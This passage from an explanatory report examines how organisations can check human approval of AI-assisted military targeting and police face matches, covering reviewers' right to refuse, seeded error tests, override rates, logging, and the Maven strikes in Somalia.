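An organisation can protect reviewers' authority to refuse by letting them reject a proposal with a short reason, such as "no source newer than 2019", and by keeping rejections out of their performance ratings. It can also stop commanders from sending a rejected proposal to one reviewer after another until somebody agrees. If each of three reviewers would approve a particular wrong proposal 30% of the time, and their judgements are independent, asking them in turn raises the chance of approval from 30% to 66%. A commander who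 wants to overrule a refusal should have to put their name to the decision and provide new evidence.

Recording refusals also improves the software. OPB reports that analysts from an American research group concluded that the training of Israel's 2021 system was biased. The system was trained on many examples of targets but few of things that human analysts had decided were not targets, because the military had not kept them. Each discarded refusal therefore made the software a little more likely to propose the same kind of mistake again.

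### Training people on the system's errors

Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for people who use these systems, with new tests when the software changes. The content of the training matters as much as whether people receive it. The Patriot crews had plenty of training, but critics of the Army's programme said it consisted of rote drills when it should have trained their judgement.

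In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested one alternative, which was to let people experience an aid's rare failures during training. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and only some had experienced its failures in training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but the training did not necessarily stop people from following a wrong diagnosis.

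An organisation could train people in a similar way using its own software's past mistakes. Target analysts might work through old cases in which a school resembled a barracks, and face examiners might study look-alikes whom the police arrested. This teaches people what the errors look like, which a general warning about automation bias does not. It cannot give them more time or another source of information, so it would have helped the Patriot crews more than it would help an officer with 20 seconds and a score.

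### When delay costs lives

If a reviewer does not respond before the deadline, a procedure can treat the lack of a response as approval or as refusal. Refusal is the natural default, because otherwise an overloaded team approves whatever it has not read. In most face searches, this default would hinder police little. Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams 15 months after the theft, so another week of checking would have done no harm. With a live face alert, refusing by default lets the person walk away, though the police may get another chance.

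Military officers reply that waiting also kills people, because a rocket crew that escapes may fire later. Blaise Misztal, of a Washington institute that promotes security cooperation with Israel, told the Post that finding and removing enemy capabilities faster shortens a war and reduces casualties. The Israeli military says its tools have reduced collateral damage and made targeting more accurate.

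A simple comparison shows when this reply holds. Let *p* be the chance that the identification is right, *c* the share of errors that a further check would catch, *W* the number of people a mistaken strike would kill, and *D* the average number who die if a strike on a real threat has to wait. The check saves lives if

(1 − p) × c × W > p × D

Take an identification that is 90% likely to be right, a check that catches 70% of errors, and a house with five people in it. The left side is 0.1 × 0.7 × 5, or 0.35. The check is worth making unless the delay costs more than about 0.4 lives for each real target, or roughly one life for every two or three. (This leaves out correct proposals that the check wrongly rejects, and civilians who die in strikes on real targets.)

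*D* may be far above 0.4 for a crew loading rockets aimed at a town, and a commander who insists on two more hours of checking in that case is probably making a mistake. *D* is close to zero for a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years, unless the enemy is about to use its contents. *D* is also likely to be low for a junior fighter asleep at home, yet Abraham's sources said that the army preferred to attack such men at home because they were easier to find there.

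The Patriot crews had the strongest claim to urgency, since they expected a missile to kill them within a minute or so. But *p* was much lower than they thought, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Urgency justifies a quick decision only if the identification is good enough, and people under attack are poorly placed to judge that. Commanders can estimate beforehand how rare real threats will be and tell the crew when to hold fire.

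## Measuring whether the approval step catches errors

Whether a further check is worth the delay depends partly on the share of errors it catches. None of the police and military organisations described so far appears to have published that figure for its own reviewers. An organisation can more easily measure its override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject, but this is a poor substitute.

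### Why the override rate misleads

The rejection rate alone doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch. If they reject 2% of the software's proposals and 2% are wrong, they may have caught every error. If 10% are wrong, they have missed at least four of every five errors. The table below uses invented figures for three teams that each reject 20 of 1,000 proposals.

| Team | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Catch rate |
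|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with good software | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Hurried, with poor software | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Rejects at random, with poor software | 100 | 2 | 18 | 2% |

A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 2%, the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Evaluators need to know how many proposals were wrong to tell which happened.

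### Planting known errors

In a seeded test, the organisation mixes proposals it knows are wrong into the reviewers' real work and counts how many they reject. Airports have long done this with X-ray screeners. Software called threat image projection inserts an artificial image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software then shows the screener whether they caught or missed the image, so that nobody searches the bag for it.

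*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling a lot of data before judging any one screener, and using a large and representative library of threats. The difficulty of an image depends on the angle of the object and on what else is in the bag, so one screener may get easier images than another.

To test whether reviewers catch errors, a police force could add pictures of volunteers who have no photograph on file to its face searches. Every candidate the software returned for them would be a look-alike, which is the kind of error reviewers most need to catch. Targeting staff could receive folders on former barracks that are now schools but are still classified as barracks. Both tests also need some proposals known to be right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

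If somebody approves a seeded item, the system must withdraw it before it reaches a detective or a weapon. A commander might reasonably refuse to allow false targets in a live system. Staff could then run the test on a copy of the system, but the reviewers would know it was a test and would probably take more care.

Seeding also tests only the reviewer's step. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered body scanners and hand searches as well as X-rays, so the failures are consistent with a good score on artificial images. The researchers who sent actors past the Essex police cameras also ran this broader kind of test, although they were measuring the software.

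### Rare errors are easier to miss

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Training does not remove the effect. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 new American screeners. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. After a round with many threats and feedback on every answer, they did better in the next round, when threats were rare again.

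Wrong proposals are rare at an approval gate. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger (2014) studied a similar situation in *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected*, in which people compared pairs of photographs taken about a year and a half apart. Participants missed a larger share of mismatches when 10% of the pairs showed two different people than when half did, and giving them a second look did not solve the problem. An earlier face-matching experiment by Markus Bindemann and colleagues (2010), *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, found no such effect, so the effect may depend on the photographs and the task.

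A classroom test in which half of the proposals are wrong is therefore likely to overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in real work. Going by the figures from the tool search, people who catch 93% of errors in such a test would catch only 70% in a job where one proposal in 100 is wrong.

Seeding can also slightly inflate the measured catch rate. If 1% of real proposals are wrong and the organisation adds one false item for every 50 real ones, errors become about three times as common, and reviewers probably become more alert. That is a benefit while the seeding continues, but if a force stops after a one-month test, its catch rate will probably fall.

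### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%. Fifty is a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible values:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of seeded errors caught, *n* is the number seeded, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

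| Caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

If ten reviewers share the 50 seeded errors equally, each sees five. If a reviewer catches three, the confidence interval for their detection rate is 23% to 88%, which is too wide to justify a warning or a bonus. These intervals understate the uncertainty if the test keeps reusing a few look-alikes, because a reviewer who misses one once will probably miss it again.

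Once a test has supplied the catch rate, the override rate becomes useful:

share of proposals that are wrong = (override rate − share of right proposals rejected) ÷ (catch rate − share of right proposals rejected)

Suppose reviewers reject 5% of real proposals, and in the seeded test they catch 80% of wrong proposals and mistakenly reject 1% of right ones. Then about 51 of every 1,000 proposals the software makes are wrong, and reviewers approve about ten of those. If the true catch rate is 67%, they approve about 20 wrong proposals per 1,000, and if it is 89%, about five. A test with 50 seeded errors is consistent with either rate, so it leaves a fourfold uncertainty about how many wrong proposals are approved.

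This calculation assumes that the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. To check that, a separate team could re-examine a random sample of approved proposals, using sources that the first reviewers did not have. If the team finds three errors in 300 approvals, the error rate among approvals is 1%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 2.9%.

An organisation should also decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the system. Hudson says American targeting lacks such a rule, and contrasts it with software engineering, where a team with an "error budget" stops releasing anything new after too many failures until it has fixed the cause. He wants credible evidence of grave civilian harm to trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. A low score in a seeded test could trigger the same suspension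 before anybody dies.

### What a log has to hold

A test measures the approval step as a whole, but to find out why a particular identification went wrong, an investigator needs a log the system made at the time.

| Entry | What an investigator could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Software version, threshold, and the database or watchlist searched | Whether this version had a known fault, and whether the right answer was available to it |
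| Everything on the screen, including image dates, scores, ranks and warnings | Whether the reviewer could have seen that the evidence was old or weak |
| The reviewer's judgement before and after seeing the proposal | Whether the software changed the reviewer's mind |
| Time spent | Whether there was time for the check that the procedure requires |
| Sources opened | Whether the reviewer looked at any independent evidence |
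| Reasons for approving or rejecting | What the reviewer thought was decisive |
| What later turned out to be true | Whether the decision was right |

A record of what the screen showed would help settle the dispute over Minab, where CNN's sources say commanders approved strikes despite warnings about outdated records. A record of which sources were opened could show whether anyone had looked at a recent image.

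Logs can also be misleading. A reviewer may leave a window open for 20 minutes without reading it, and reviewers who must give a reason every time may paste in the same sentence. Logs include a reviewer's initial judgement only if the procedure makes reviewers record one before they see the proposal.

The US military has had trouble answering the more basic question of whether it used AI at all. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find them. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian in the strikes and sent his family a letter of condolence.

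When reporters for Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson said an internal investigation had found no indication that anyone had used it. The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. If nobody can tell which strikes involved AI, the investigation's finding is weak evidence that this one did not.

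Al-Rawi's death does not prove that the identification was wrong, because the car may have been the intended target. The statement came from one spokesperson about one strike, and a classified record may exist elsewhere, but investigators may not have looked for one. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that none has examined the technology used to select the target.

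The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, has since created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. Readers of the report on the Chinese ship would have learned from such a notice that a chatbot had helped to write it, but not which claims came from the chatbot.

### Missing records of civilian harm

The last row of the log records what later turned out to be true, and even an organisation that keeps a complete log needs outside information to fill it in. The Pentagon had been building a database that could have supplied some of that information. In a review dated 13 May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026) examined a 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm and responding to it better. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. It included a data platform for tracking harm, which staff expected to start using on 1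 October 2025.

By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed four. That month officials proposed major changes to the programme. The department had fully implemented none of the objectives by the deadline at the end of September 2025. In April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision on the proposed changes, but parts of the department had already ended funding for the platform, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff.

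Some of the delay predated the cuts. Fifteen parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not assign primary responsibility for the actions until December 2024. The inspector general recommended a plan to ensure the department complies with federal law on civilian casualties, but the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that the department needed one.

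The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) quotes a harsher view from Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre until officials forced him out. He calls the inspector general's review a whitewash and says the centre now exists only on paper. Bryant has a personal grievance, but he also worked inside the programme. Just Security notes concerns about the political independence of the inspector general's office, but finds that many of the review's conclusions match earlier independent research.

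The gap in the data became obvious the next day, when Admiral Cooper told senators that Minab was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of after more than 13,600 American strikes on Iran. When a senator asked about reports of strikes on 22 schools and several hospitals, he answered, "There's no way we can corroborate that." Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents of civilian harm in the war, though some of these may have been Israeli strikes. One known incident in 13,600 strikes would be evidence of a very low error rate only if someone had looked for others.

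### Somalia before and after Maven

Outside groups have tried to judge military AI by the harm they can count. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which come from Airwars.

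| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19.

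The increase in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. The share rose from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). That is a rise of roughly six percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of four points to a rise of 17.

Shabibi does not claim to have proved that Maven caused the increase, and names other possible causes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

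The timing suggests that the change of rules explains the first rise in strikes. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration that spring, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in all of 2018. Both periods averaged just under four strikes a month, so the arrival of Maven made no visible difference to the pace at first. The pace then jumped to 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019, and the declaration is a less obvious cause of that increase.

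Later years also suggest that the number of strikes depends more on the president than on software. According to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*, there were 219 strikes in Somalia in Trump's first term, 51 under President Biden, and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. Strikes fell under Biden even though Maven was spreading through the armed forces at the time.

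None of this explains why civilian deaths per strike may have risen. Looser rules could have raised them, as could a change in when or where the military struck. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an analysis by Arab journalists of 884 American and coalition air operations, which linked especially high civilian losses to strikes at night or in the early morning, when families are at home. Software that finds more targets could also lead a force to strike weaker ones, even if each detection is correct.

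Monitors may also have heard about a larger share of the deaths after 2017, as journalists and human rights groups paid more attention to the war. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts 91 to 167 civilian deaths in incidents that US forces have confirmed or that at least two credible sources support. Shabibi's two minimum counts total 104 deaths in only four years, which is more than Airwars' lower figure of 91. Unless Airwars has revised its records since, his analysis probably includes reports with weaker support, which are the kind most likely to increase when more people are looking.

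The official counts are no better a measure, since American forces accept only five of these deaths. The Intercept (2019) describes a strike that US Africa Command said had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child. Mistakes also go the other way. According to The Intercept (2021), the Pentagon withdrew its earlier acknowledgement of killing civilians in nine of 11 incidents.

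Palantir told Shabibi that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. He answers that there is no evidence that it reduced harm. The Somali figures do not show that Maven reduced or increased harm. Early versions of its software may have been too poor to have much effect either way. According to Bot Mutiny, Katrina Manson's book puts their detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. The developers had trained the software on drone footage from Somalia, so it may have worked better there.

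To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know which strikes used Maven's output and compare them with unassisted strikes from the same months under the same rules. The researcher would also need to know why each civilian was killed. If a strike on a real militant kills his neighbour, the identification was right, so a reviewer checking identifications would have had no error to catch.

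Even with those records, the strikes in Somalia would be too small a sample. A researcher would need about 610 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 14% to 20% in the share of harmful strikes. There were more than enough strikes in Iran, but Hudson reports that Maven supported almost all of them, which leaves very few unsupported strikes for comparison.

### When nobody complains

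Outcome data also depend on someone outside the military reporting harm. Airwars found cases in Pentagon files in which analysts thought they had seen Islamic State fighters holding weapons. A review of better images showed that there had been no weapons, but only after someone alleged civilian harm. Without those allegations, the identifications would have counted as correct. A Pulitzer Center article cites a 2020 study which found that most civilian casualty incidents since the 11 September 2001 attacks had gone uninvestigated.

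When the military does investigate, the burden of proof affects how many civilian deaths it counts. After strikes near Jamaame in Somalia in November 2025, a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths during fighting and air strikes in the area. Africa Command concluded that the information did not make American responsibility more likely than not, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. That conclusion may be right, since there was also fighting on the ground. But the official total excludes unproven cases as well as disproved ones, so anyone who uses it to judge the approval step will treat them alike.

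Police forces can check a match more easily, because they can ask the person they have stopped who they are. London's Metropolitan Police publishes figures for its live deployments, including the number of faces scanned, alerts, false alerts and arrests. These figures are most informative about people whose identity an officer has checked. If an operator rejects an alert, or the person disappears into the crowd, the force may never find out whether the match was right.

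In Essex, officers acted on 143 of 173 alerts, and the force reported no false matches. Even if officers confirmed the identity of all 143 people, the true rate of wrong matches among such stops could still be as high as about 2.6%. If the other 30 alerts were all wrong, 17% of all alerts were wrong. The real share is probably much lower, but the published figures do not rule out 17%.

Errors in database searches leave fewer traces. Suppose a reviewer approves the wrong candidate, and a detective visits the man, hears a convincing alibi and drops him from the inquiry. The man has no reason to complain, because he does not know software chose him. The detective has no form for reporting the error, so the reviewer hears nothing and may assume the match was correct. If police instead arrest the man and prosecutors later drop the charge, the court file may not mention the search.

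A force could close much of this gap by requiring detectives to report whether each candidate they receive was confirmed by independent evidence, ruled out, or left unresolved. Unresolved cases would need their own category, because a force that counts them as correct will report fewer errors the less it investigates.
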